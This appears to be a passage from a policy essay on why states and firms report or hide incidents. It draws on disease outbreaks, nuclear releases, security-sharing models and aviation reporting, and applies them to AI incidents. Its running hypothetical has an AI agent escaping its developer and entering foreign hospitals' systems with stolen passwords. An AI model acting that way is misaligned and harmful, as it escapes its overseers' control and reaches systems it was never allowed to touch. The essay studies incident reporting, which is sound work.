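The earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident in March 2011 were already world news, and Japan declared a nuclear emergency the same evening. The accident therefore did not test whether a state would be willing to send a first notice. Other governments wanted to know what would happen next. The IAEA passed on what Japan confirmed but did not then issue its own forecasts, so states made their own judgements. Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant when the United States told its citizens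 within about 80 kilometres to leave. Later that year, IAEA members gave the agency the task of analysing such emergencies and forecasting how they might develop.

In April 2011, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the Pacific to make room for more dangerous water. South Korea complained that it had received no notice beforehand. Whether the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident required notice depends on whether the release could have been significant for safety in Korea, and the Convention leaves that initial judgment to Japan.

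A closer parallel to Chernobyl came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission, and no state reported an accident. France's radiation safety institute placed the most likely origin between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied that any of its plants was responsible. The amounts over Europe were far too small to harm anyone there, so a state that had caused the release could have argued that it had no duty to notify its neighbours. Thirty years of improvements in instruments had made the cloud easy to find, but no state admitted responsibility even after it was detected.

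An AI incident may be even harder to trace. Investigators can learn something about the source of radioactive material from its composition, and they can use wind records to trace it to a region. The hospitals in country B may see only a login with a valid password from a commercial cloud provider, while a developer in country A holds the logs that would explain it.

### From SARS to the International Health Regulations

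The older disease rules had a different fault: WHO could learn of an outbreak and still be unable to tell anyone. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) describes how this happened with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). On 27 November 2002, a Canadian network that scans news media alerted WHO to possible influenza in southern China. WHO asked the Chinese government for details, but the government dismissed the request. WHO had no authority to inform other countries without China's consent.

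China reported 300 cases and five deaths on 11 February 2003, the day after a second formal request. It later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November, 87 days before that report. Later in February an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and gave the disease to residents and international travellers. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, 15 weeks after the Canadian network's message. SARS reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people, and *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* cites estimates of its economic cost ranging from $30 billion to $100 billion. The doctor's journey shows how quickly an action window can close, since a single traveller spread the outbreak from Guangdong province to people who could carry it abroad.

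SARS gave urgency to a reform that had dragged on since 1995. The resulting International Health Regulations (2005), in force since June 2007, bind 196 countries. The earlier rules required notice of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The new ones cover any event that may become a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever its cause. Countries must report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, a health ministry answers four questions: whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. The risk of travel or trade restrictions,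 which can penalize a country for reporting, is therefore also one of the grounds for reporting.

Article 6 of the Regulations gives a state 24 hours to report an event after assessing it, and an annex allows national authorities 48 hours to assess an urgent one. Think Global Health, an online magazine, summarises the deadline more strictly, as 24 hours from detection. Under the actual rules, a government could take up to three days after the news reached the capital and still comply, which is slightly longer than the Soviet silence over Chernobyl. The news may also reach the capital slowly, since Think Global Health points to political, economic and social obstacles between local clinics and national governments. Those delays occur before any international deadline starts.

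The Regulations also let WHO use information from the press, laboratories and other unofficial sources. WHO must first ask the state concerned to verify the information, and the state has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the state will not cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may share the information with other countries without the state's consent. WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency after hearing from a committee of experts, at least one of whom the affected state has nominated.

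Amendments in force since September 2025 add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", a mechanism to coordinate funding, and a committee to help states carry out their duties. The committee cannot punish states, and the funding mechanism does not pay them for reporting. The 24-hour rule remains. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they do not bind it.

### Publishing without consent

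WHO's new authority should matter most to governments that expect a harsh reaction. Ge models their choice of whether to report as a game among the state with the outbreak, WHO, and a group of powerful countries that can send help (m) and impose bans (b). The state loses 1 from a severe outbreak that draws no response. A response changes the loss to 1 − m + b, so without further pressure the state reports only if it expects the help to outweigh the bans.

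Both depend on α, the state's political and economic integration with the powerful countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once those countries are sure that the outbreak is severe, they choose

m = (1 + α) / γ  and  b = (1 − α) / λ

where γ and λ measure how costly it is for them to send help and to impose bans. They send more help to a close partner because its troubles spill over into their own economies, and for the same reason they are slower to cut it off.

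When γ = 4 and λ = 2, a well-connected state with α = 0.6 can expect to gain 0.4 from help and lose 0.2 from bans, so it reports. An isolated state with α = 0.1 can expect to gain about 0.28 and lose 0.45, so it keeps quiet. But if WHO is ready to publish anyway, the isolated state will suffer the bans whether or not it reports, so it reports to avoid the embarrassment of being publicly contradicted. In terms of the signalling model discussed earlier, WHO has made silence slightly worse for the state than reporting.

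To test this, Ge compared the number of notices in Disease Outbreak News, WHO's public bulletin, before and after the reform. Notices about states isolated from the United States and its allies increased, while isolation from China or Russia had no such effect. This fits the argument, but the bulletin is an imperfect measure of governments' willingness to report. WHO writes it, and the same reform widened the range of reportable events and allowed WHO to publish without the government's consent. The number of notices alone therefore can't show whether governments came forward or WHO overruled them.

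This hardly affects the receivers, who get the warning either way, but it matters a great deal for fairness. The remedy works by exposing isolated states to bans that well-connected states mostly escape, so isolated states might understandably resist a similar body for AI.

### Limits on bans, and Omicron

The Regulations are also meant to reduce the penalty itself. A country may go beyond WHO's recommendations, but under Article 43 its measures should have a scientific basis and should not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. If it turns travellers or goods away for more than 24 hours, it must explain why to WHO within 48 hours of acting. WHO can ask, but not force, it to reconsider.

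Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, found that nearly a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's recommendations in the 2009 influenza pandemic, and again in the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Worsnop argues that WHO's declaration of an emergency unintentionally provoked such barriers. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, examine border restrictions during COVID-19 and likewise trace the failure of the Regulations to the effects of information, though other scholars might suspect evasion or empty promises. If they are right, the announcement that helps other states protect themselves also gives them a reason to impose barriers on the country that reported the outbreak.

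The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus is the best-known example. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021 and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would halt flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The United States and dozens of other countries followed within days, although WHO advised against blanket bans. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had been in Europe before South Africa reported it. The American ban nevertheless covered only southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to a punishment for the country's skill at genetic sequencing. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, when the variant was spreading fast in both countries.

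The bans may have given other countries some time to prepare, but not much, because the virus had already arrived. Much of the harm to South Africa therefore came with little protection for anyone else. Receiving states would have given up very little by promising to impose bans only when they could still keep a virus out.

Omicron is weaker evidence that penalties prevent reporting. South Africa did report the variant, though it had reason to expect trouble, since Britain had stopped flights from the country over an earlier variant in December 2020. Its scientists work in open international networks, and laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had also sequenced Omicron, so South Africa could have kept it secret for days at most. Better evidence of deterrence would be a country that saw what happened to South Africa and then kept a discovery to itself, but by definition nobody can name such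 a country.

### Unable or unwilling

Governments may report an outbreak late because they do not know about it or because they do not want to report it. In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop used data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that lack of capacity did not explain all of the delay and that unwillingness to report contributed too. Donors tend to favour lack of capacity as the explanation, because they can then help by paying for laboratories. Worsnop still considers better surveillance critical, but it may not shorten delays unless governments also suffer less economic and political harm when they report.

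Bird flu in East Asia shows how hard it is to separate weak detection from reluctance to report in a single case. Indonesia unofficially detected the H5N1 strain in August 2003 but declared it only on 25 January 2004. Vietnam, Laos, Thailand and Cambodia all declared outbreaks in the 17 days up to that date. The National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) considers it highly unlikely that the disease spread on that timetable. It attributes the timing partly to weak laboratories and partly to pressure to protect poultry exports and tourism. The clustering of declarations is at least consistent with a penalty for reporting that shrinks once a neighbour has declared an outbreak, since buyers who already distrust the region's poultry have less business left to withdraw.

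Other studies find patterns that fit either explanation. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* reports the association in its title. A free press makes an outbreak harder to hide, but countries that have one may also have better clinics. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* links shorter delays to civil liberties and human development, and attributes an improvement to the adoption of the new Regulations. It also notes that the result may have been distorted because the gap between WHO's reports and those on ProMED-mail, a public outbreak-reporting service, fell sharply in 2003, four years before the Regulations took effect.

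*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* points out that WHO generally needs both a laboratory result and the consent of national authorities to confirm an outbreak, so a late confirmation may reflect slow testing or official reluctance. All these data sets include only outbreaks that came to light. They omit any small outbreak that a government hid until it died out, which suggests that the studies understate concealment. But they also omit outbreaks that nobody noticed, so the bias does not show how much of the problem is unwillingness to report and how much is inability to detect.

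### Vaccine in return for a report

The meningitis study by Laxminarayan and colleagues gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the consequences of reporting changed twice while the disease stayed the same. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated from 1988. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated their checks on pilgrims from countries where the disease was common, so a government that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. Then, after a large epidemic in 1996, WHO set up a group that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that reported weekly case numbers above a threshold.

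The data cover 54 African countries from 1966 to 2002, and the main regressions use the years from 1980. For each country and year, the researchers recorded whether the country reported any meningitis cases and whether that had changed since the year before. They compared the average change in each policy period with the trend before 1988, allowed for fixed differences between countries, and dropped the transition years 1988 and 1996. They used measles reports as a check, because neither policy should have affected them. The table shows the yearly change in the share of countries reporting, in percentage points relative to the earlier trend.

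| | Vaccination requirement (1989–1995) | Vaccine supply (1997–2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles | −1.6 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 (weakly significant) | +6.6 |

Five points a year is between two and three of the 54 countries. Over seven years, that would mean about 19 fewer countries reporting than the earlier trend implied, so the effect is large if it is real.

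The countries that stopped reporting were mostly those with few cases. Reporting fell much less in the 21 countries of the "meningitis belt", where epidemics are common, than elsewhere. A country with a long record of epidemics would not have been believed if it had suddenly reported none, but one with a handful of cases could stop reporting unnoticed. Reporting outside the belt rose sharply again once countries could get vaccine by reporting. The total number of reported cases did not fall significantly under the Saudi rule. The missing reports were of small outbreaks, the stage at which a warning is most useful.

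The researchers considered whether the policies had changed how much disease occurred rather than how much was reported. If vaccinating pilgrims had stopped outbreaks, reports from the worst-affected countries should have shown a similar drop, but theirs was much smaller. If the vaccine supply had prevented epidemics, reports should have fallen after 1996, but they rose. The standard reporting method that WHO introduced along with the vaccine could have produced some of the increase. But it should have helped most inside the belt, and the increase was greater outside it.

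The evidence for the vaccine supply is stronger than the evidence for the Saudi rule. The rule's negative effect on reporting weakens when measles is the comparison. The study also measures that effect from 1987, when the outbreak that prompted the rule had pushed the number of reporting countries to its peak, so some decline was likely anyway. It finds a larger drop in Muslim countries, as one would expect if the Hajj mattered, but it counts a country as Muslim if more than 1 per cent of its population is. That leaves six countries in the comparison group, too few to tell the two groups apart. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that an observational study can't prove causation.

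Aid may have worked here because the penalty was modest. Trouble at the Saudi border is much less serious than the losses Peru suffered after reporting cholera. The National Research Council notes that medical assistance is often worth several orders of magnitude less than the sanctions a report provokes. A few million doses of vaccine will not persuade a government to report an outbreak if it stands to lose its beef exports. In the example of country A, aid of 10 would have been enough to make reporting worthwhile with a penalty of 60, but not with one of 90.

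Where the penalty for reporting is large, aid has to be closer to compensation, which governments have long paid to farmers. When a vet finds bird flu, the state kills the flock, so a farmer who reports a sick hen may lose every bird. Governments have generally paid 75 to 90 per cent of what live animals were worth before the outbreak. If they pay too little, farmers hide their animals, and if they pay too much, people bring in animals from elsewhere to collect the money. The National Research Council repeats the World Bank's advice to pay within 24 hours, because farmers also hold back reports when they expect late payment. To pay that fast, officials need a register of every household's animals and a source of funds before an outbreak starts.

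## Why shared lessons tempt states to free-ride

Governments pay farmers who report sick hens, but no one pays country A for its lesson about the package server. Each of the many countries that could use the lesson would gain only a little from it, and none is in immediate danger.

To produce a shared lesson, a country must investigate a failure and then disclose what it found. Country A investigates the failure largely for its own sake, since its developer doesn't want another agent to escape. Disclosing the findings mostly helps others, because A has the lesson whether or not it tells anyone.

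Suppose that 20 states have AI developers and that the lesson is worth 5 to each of them. One of these states, A, would lose 4 by investigating and 30 by disclosing. A investigates, because it gains 5 and loses only 4. It doesn't disclose, because it would lose 30 and gain nothing, even though the other 19 states would gain 95 in total.

The other states could offer to cover A's cost, but none would pay 30 alone for a lesson worth 5 to it. Seven states together would gain 35, so they could split the cost at about 4.3 each. But each of the seven would rather be among the 12 that read the published lesson without paying.

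The cost of 30 includes more than the work of writing a report. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) lists staff time, damage to reputation, lost business partners and a lower share price among the costs to a firm that discloses a security breach. These costs may be smaller for AI failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that much information about AI incidents is less sensitive than information about cyberattacks, and that removing names and pooling the data is a solvable engineering problem. If this cut A's cost from 30 to 4, any one of the other states would gain by paying it. But hiding the source is harder when only a few developers could have built the agent.

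Developers seem to behave much as the example predicts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says they have detailed logs of their own systems' failures but little information about anyone else's. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that AI failure modes and operational lessons are "currently learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all". This could also be because developers lack a convenient place to send reports, so it doesn't prove that the burden of sharing stops them.

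Free-riding can also discourage investigation. If A thinks another state may publish the same lesson, it expects to gain less from its own investigation. With a one-in-two chance of getting the lesson free, an investigation that costs 4 brings an average benefit of only 2.5, so A does better to wait. In this example, A stops investigating once the chance exceeds one in five.

### Lessons in return for lessons

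States could make access depend on contributing. Suppose each of the 20 states discovers one lesson a year, and only states that add their lesson to a common pool may read the others. If the other 19 contribute, a state that withholds its lesson saves 30 but loses access to lessons worth 95, so disclosing leaves it 65 better off. This arrangement turns a public good into a club good, but it works only if the members can exclude non-contributors, judge what each member contributes and prevent leaks.

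The threat of exclusion has to be credible. Severe punishments often aren't, because they hurt the punishers too, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The pool loses no lessons when it shuts out a state that contributes nothing, but its members can still be hurt, because AI accidents can cross borders. If an excluded country never hears about the package server, the next escaped agent may come from there and enter the members' hospitals. Members will therefore be tempted to tell it anyway, and a state that expects this has little reason to contribute.

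Members must also be able to tell a good lesson from a poor one. Suppose A can write two vague pages for 1 instead of a proper report for 30, saving 29. If the others notice and bar it for the following year, it loses the 65 it would have gained from honest membership. A therefore gains on average by cheating unless the others have at least about a 45 per cent chance of noticing. They may struggle to reach that level, since A holds the logs they would need to see what its report leaves out.

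Leaks matter because they let outsiders receive lessons without contributing. If half of the lessons leak, a state loses only 47.5 by being excluded, which is still more than the 30 it loses by disclosing. Contributing stops being worthwhile once about 68 per cent of them leak. But leaks also spread A's embarrassment beyond the club. If that raises its loss from disclosure to 60, contributing stops being worthwhile at about 37 per cent.

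Naghizadeh and Liu analyse such an arrangement among firms as an N-person prisoner's dilemma, which extends the two-player game to any number of players. In their simplest version, each of N firms gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L if it discloses itself. Whatever the others do, a firm is better off by L if it stays silent. Yet all of them prefer full disclosure to none if

G > L / (N − 1)

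The example of 20 states easily meets this condition, since 5 is greater than 30/19, or about 1.6. The condition is harder to meet if lessons overlap, because the twentieth report then adds less than the first. Lessons may overlap when many developers use the same software.

Naghizadeh and Liu then let the firms play repeatedly. Nobody can observe perfectly whether a firm has disclosed everything, but an outside assessor can rate the reports, with some errors. They prove that such ratings can sustain disclosure among firms that care enough about the future. Without an assessor, firms can sustain disclosure by telling one another which firms they believe are complying. The proofs show that suitable rewards and punishments exist, not that real firms would agree on them. A government that expects to lose the next election may also care less about future lessons than the theory requires.

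### When the reader is a rival

In practice, A may mind who reads its lesson, though we have assumed so far that it doesn't. A developer in C might use the lesson to avoid the same five-hour failure and bring a competing agent to market sooner. The report also shows how skilled A's agent is at finding and using stolen passwords. If some companies in A still run the leaky server, attackers can learn from the report where to look.

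C can still use the lesson without leaving less for D, but A now loses something when C reads it. Suppose A loses 10 for each rival in the pool, on top of 30 in other losses. With six rivals among the other 19 members, A loses 90 in total and still joins, because it gains 95. With seven, it would lose 100, so it stays out.

Safety research has the same problem. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures may also advance a system's capabilities, so governments that want to spread safety may hesitate to share the knowledge behind it. A could remove the sensitive details, but a developer in C may need them to find the gap in its own server. A would give away less if it shared only with allies, but it would then leave out the countries whose accidents it may have most reason to fear.

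### Two models of sharing between firms

Economists took up these questions after the US government began to encourage Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, in which companies in an industry pool information about cyberattacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each want to protect a set of data. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and shares a portion θ₁ of what it learns, where θ₁ lies between 0 and 1. Firm 2 does likewise. Each firm minimises its expected loss from a breach plus its own spending:

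P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

P₁ is the probability of a breach at firm 1, and L₁ is the resulting loss. The probability falls as firm 1 spends more and as it receives more help from firm 2. Gordon and colleagues assume that a partner's help never makes a firm's own spending more useful, and usually makes it less so. They also assume that sharing costs nothing in itself and that neither firm profits from a breach at the other. These last two assumptions remove the disclosure cost and the rivalry of the earlier examples.

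In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of the receiver's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 100 if it were alone, and shares either half of what it learns or nothing.

| | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 100 | 100 |
| Both share half | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Only firm 2 shares half | 50 | 100 |

Each firm has the same level of security in all three rows. Mutual sharing saves each firm 33.3, but firm 1 saves another 16.7 if it stops sharing while firm 2 continues. Firm 2 must then spend more on its own protection, and firm 1 receives half the benefit of that extra spending. Gordon and colleagues conclude that two firms free to choose would share nothing. In this example, firm 2 ends up no worse off than if neither had shared, because sharing is free. If disclosure had even a small cost, firm 2 would have been better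 off not sharing.

If somebody could enforce sharing at no cost, both firms would gain, though their data might not be safer. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the probability of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm saves more on security than it loses from the higher risk. Even under enforced sharing, the two firms together spend too little on security, because each ignores how its spending benefits the other. Governments that rely on one another's lessons might similarly cut back on investigators.

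Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for the other's actual losses and paying it a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if both did what was best for the pair. Each firm would then count the other's losses as its own. If states used this scheme, state A would owe state B money whenever a developer in B had a breach. Someone would have to verify B's losses and estimate how much A's lessons could have reduced them, and A would have to accept the bill.

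The second model, from *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005), makes competition central and is more optimistic. Two firms sell similar products. They first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares can lose customers if its admissions leak out. In one of the paper's examples, a security company cut its ties in 2003 with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, saying that the centre had passed confidential reports to third parties.

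On the other side of the balance, a firm's sharing makes customers more confident in its competitor's products. The competitor can then raise its price, which lets the sharing firm charge more too. If a firm's leakage cost depends only on how much it shares, and equals αs² when it shares a portion s, their condition for the best choice reduces to

s = b₂dt / (4αb₁)

Here t is the firm's security spending and d is the strength of the confidence effect. b₁ is how strongly a firm's sales fall when it raises its own price, and b₂ is how readily customers switch between the two products. With b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0.8, d = 0.5, t = 2 and α = 0.5, the firm shares 40 per cent of what it knows. If leaks become twice as costly, it shares 20 per cent.

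Gal-Or and Ghose find that sharing by one firm encourages the other to share and to spend on security. Larger firms share more. Firms with closely competing products also share more because they have more to gain from softer price competition, provided that one firm's security spending doesn't take too many customers from the other. But if a competitor's disclosures drive a firm's customers away, neither firm shares anything.

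Governments don't set the prices of AI agents, so the part of this mechanism that works through prices has no obvious counterpart between states, though the part that works through confidence might. Exporters in several countries would all benefit if A's published lesson reassured hospitals everywhere that developers had closed the gap, and all lose if it convinced hospitals that no agent is safe. The model by Gordon and colleagues seems more reliable for lessons between governments, since its pessimistic result doesn't depend on how the public reacts to bad news.

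### Who supplies a lesson anyway

Some states will disclose without a club because they have more at stake than others. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a common interest doesn't by itself give a group's members a reason to act on it. His dictionary entry on the theory, *collective action* (Olson 2008), gives two conditions, either of which can make action possible.

Free-riding is less tempting in a small group. If two identical firms would benefit equally from a new tax loophole, each gets half of what its lobbying achieves, and each will notice what the other does. With ten firms the share is a tenth, and with a million it is too small to give any firm a reason to lobby. If only three countries had advanced AI developers, each could see fairly easily whether the others were disclosing and respond in kind. Bargaining would also be easier among so few, but the three might be fierce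 rivals, which would make an agreement to share lessons less attractive.

Olson's other condition is a selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on whether a member has contributed. Professional associations, for example, offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. A pool of lessons open only to contributors works the same way. An insurer could also refuse to cover developers who don't report their failures.

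Unequal stakes can also help get a lesson published. Suppose that A's companies sell agents in all the other 19 countries and would lose customers if an accident happened in any of them. If publishing the lesson prevents losses of 35, A will spend the 30 itself and the others will benefit for free. Or one receiving state may value the lesson at 40 and pay A to publish it. Olson calls this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may supply some AI safety this way while pursuing their own interests, but warn that uncoordinated decisions by such powers could also intensify a race between them.

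A lesson needs different numbers of contributors at different stages. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* distinguishes global public goods that need a single best effort, those that depend on the weakest link, and those that depend on everyone's combined efforts. Finding out how the agent escaped takes one good investigation. Preventing a repeat depends on the weakest link, since the next agent will escape from the one developer that didn't check its server. Building a large collection of lessons about different failures takes combined efforts.

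In the Task Force chapter, Barrett writes that one country will probably supply a good that takes a single effort if that country's own benefit exceeds the whole cost. The polio vaccines met this condition. An American charity funded their development for the United States, and other countries then used them too. Many vaccines for tropical diseases don't meet it, because the countries that could afford the research don't suffer from the diseases.

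A further obstacle to obtaining lessons is that A and its developer hold the logs of the escaped agent. Any country with good laboratories could have looked for a polio vaccine, but here the state with the most to gain can't simply investigate the incident itself and has to persuade A to disclose.

When no single country gains enough to pay for a good alone, several can still share the cost. Barrett thinks this is quite likely for goods that must be provided in full or not at all. European states built the particle physics laboratory CERN this way. Seven states could likewise each promise to pay a seventh of A's cost of 30, on condition that all seven pay. Any state that withdrew would then lose the lesson, so none would have a reason to withdraw. But a lesson that leaves each payer less than 1 ahead does not justify years of negotiation, as CERN did, so a standing fund for many lessons would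 make more sense.

The smallpox campaign shows why it is risky to assume that large benefits will attract enough money. Eradicating the disease saved the world an estimated $1.35 billion a year, while outside assistance to the campaign totaled about $98 million. Barrett describes the voluntary contributions as miserly, and the campaign only narrowly succeeded.

### Warnings can be public goods too

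Like lessons, warnings can look like public goods, although so far they have looked like messages with one interested reader. Laxminarayan and Malani write of the "obvious global public goods nature" of warnings about disease outbreaks, and Barrett also classes outbreak reporting as a global public good. Whiteside (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, cites the lighthouse, the textbook example of a public good, whose warning light benefits every ship.

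The objection is correct. Nearly every country can use news of a new influenza virus at the same time. If warnings and lessons create different incentives, the reason must be something other than how many countries can use them. It may be that those who receive a warning have more concentrated, more urgent and more easily identified stakes than those who receive a lesson.

The concentration of a benefit matters only because it affects the largest stake that any single state has, and that stake matters more than the number of states that share the benefit. A lesson worth 5 to each of 19 states has the same total value as a warning worth 95 to B alone. B would pay 30 for the warning, but no single state would pay that for the lesson. Now suppose that a pandemic warning is worth 200 to each of the 19 states. Its benefit is spread as widely as the lesson's, yet any one of those states would pay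 30 rather than go without. Each may still hope that another will pay first, which makes this a game of chicken rather than a prisoners' dilemma.

Urgency discourages a state from waiting for others to contribute, but it also leaves no time to negotiate, so it helps states share warnings only if they have already agreed on the terms.

States can identify a warning's receiver only once the harm has begun to move. Before the accident, nobody knows whose hospitals the agent will enter. If 95 is at stake and each of the 19 states is equally likely to be the victim, each has an average stake of 5, the same as with the lesson. The two kinds of report can therefore look the same to states negotiating a treaty. But a treaty on warnings can require whichever state turns out to be the victim to pay the sender afterwards. With a lesson, there is usually no single state to charge because the benefits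 remain spread across many states.

The reply is generally true, but there are exceptions for both lessons and warnings. If developers in only two countries use a design, a lesson about its flaw has few readers, each with a large stake. If the same flaw is about to cause minor damage in a hundred countries, a warning may have many readers, but none willing to pay for it.

The reply also leaves out two differences that don't depend on the receivers' stakes. A warning can bring the sending state help while the harm is still spreading, or protect it from being mistaken for an attacker, but five months later both advantages have largely gone. It is also easier to expose a state that withholds a warning than one that withholds a lesson. In Laxminarayan and Malani's model, WHO learns that a country hid an outbreak if the outbreak grows into an epidemic. But if a developer in C repeats A's mistake,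 the accident doesn't show that A already knew how to prevent it.

### The game that lessons present

The dilemma is over disclosure, since a state has reason to investigate anyway as long as the findings are worth more to it than the resources it spends on them. The table shows a state's yearly gain from exchanging lessons. It excludes the value of the state's own lesson, which the state has whether or not it discloses that lesson.

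| Other states that disclose | Discloses | Stays silent, lessons public | Stays silent, lessons for contributors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 12 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 19 | 65 | 95 | 0 |

When lessons are public, a state does better by 30 in every row if it stays silent. No state therefore discloses, and all 20 end with 0, when each would have had 65 if all had disclosed. This is a prisoners' dilemma with many players, and so a collaboration problem. Barrett (1999) writes that in a single round of such a game, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good".

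If only contributors can read the lessons, a state does better to disclose its own when more than six others contribute, and to withhold it when fewer than six do. Universal silence and universal disclosure are then both equilibria. Conditional access turns the collaboration problem into a kind of coordination problem, provided that exclusion is credible, members can judge contributions and few lessons leak. Even then, a pool with three founding members would cost each of them 30 a year for lessons worth 10. All members gain only once the pool has at least eight, so a smaller pool would need a sponsor to cover its members' losses until the eighth joins.

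## How aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity get lessons shared

When anyone can read a lesson, each of the 20 states in the example does best by keeping its own lessons private. Companies and governments in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity have faced the same incentive for decades and have found several ways to weaken it.

Failing to share a safety lesson can lead to deaths. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other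 airlines.

These are the main schemes that now carry such information:

| Scheme | Who reports | What they send | Protection for the reporter | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation under Annex 13 | The state where the accident happened | Causes and safety recommendations | Investigators do not assign blame | Anyone, once the final report is out |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Pilots, cabin crew, controllers, mechanics | Mistakes, hazards, near misses | No names; limited immunity from penalties | Anyone |
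| International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) | A coordinator in each member country | Events at nuclear plants, with causes and repairs | No public access | Approved users |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Companies that run nuclear plants | Operating events | Confidentiality | Members |
| Cybersecurity sharing centres | Companies in one industry | Attacks and weaknesses | Confidentiality | Members |
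| US Automated Indicator Sharing | Companies and public bodies | Technical signs of attack | No names without consent; protection from lawsuits | Participants |

### A duty to investigate

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes the state where an accident happened responsible for finding out what went wrong, so that there are lessons to share. This means no state can wait for another to investigate. Other states connected to the flight, such as the one where the aircraft was built, may send representatives to take part in the investigation. IATA's *Closing the Investigation Gap* (2026), a paper by the airlines' trade association, describes an investigation's purpose as finding the contributing factors and preventing a recurrence, without apportioning blame or liability.

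The state investigating an accident must send a preliminary report within 30 days to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that the state may mark this report confidential. The state must publish the final report as soon as possible, and within 12 months if it can. If it needs longer, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

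Many states miss these deadlines. IATA (2023) found that only 96 of 214 investigations from 2018 to 2022 conformed to the rules. That count seems lenient, since only 31 reports came out in less than a year and another 58 took between one and three years. Later figures look better. *Driving Safety*, a joint paper by IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA, which represent airlines, manufacturers and pilots, gives the share of accidents with a final report as 57 per cent for 2018–2023, and IATA's 2026 paper gives 63 per cent for 2019–2023. Some of the improvement is simply late reports eventually appearing. But about 75 of the 203 accidents in the 2026 count still had no completed report, although all were more than two years old. Fewer than 10 per cent of interim statements met the requirements.

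IATA lists several likely causes: too little money or expertise, investigators with outdated skills, and accidents too complex for a small agency. Many investigators in Asia and the Pacific, it adds, work inside the ministry or aviation authority whose conduct they may have to examine. That could make a government reluctant to publish, not just slow, and studies of disease reporting face the same ambiguity. IATA recommends a survey to establish the causes, so its list is an informed guess. ICAO audits states' compliance, but IATA notes that the audit score doesn't specifically measure how prompt or how good the reports are.

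A state that can't manage an investigation may hand it to another state or to a regional body. According to Wei and Heim, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has no power to regulate, gets help by letting outside experts and companies take part in its investigations. Companies cooperate partly because they learn what the investigators find early, while everyone else has to wait for the final report.

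### Immunity for people who admit mistakes

Investigators learn of a crash even if nobody reports it, but they seldom hear of a near miss unless the crew reports it, which may mean admitting to a violation. Yet most of the lessons come from near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm.

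After the TWA crash the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a voluntary scheme for such admissions and asked the space agency NASA to run it. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the reason: an outside agency could guarantee anonymity, and people would then report more. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

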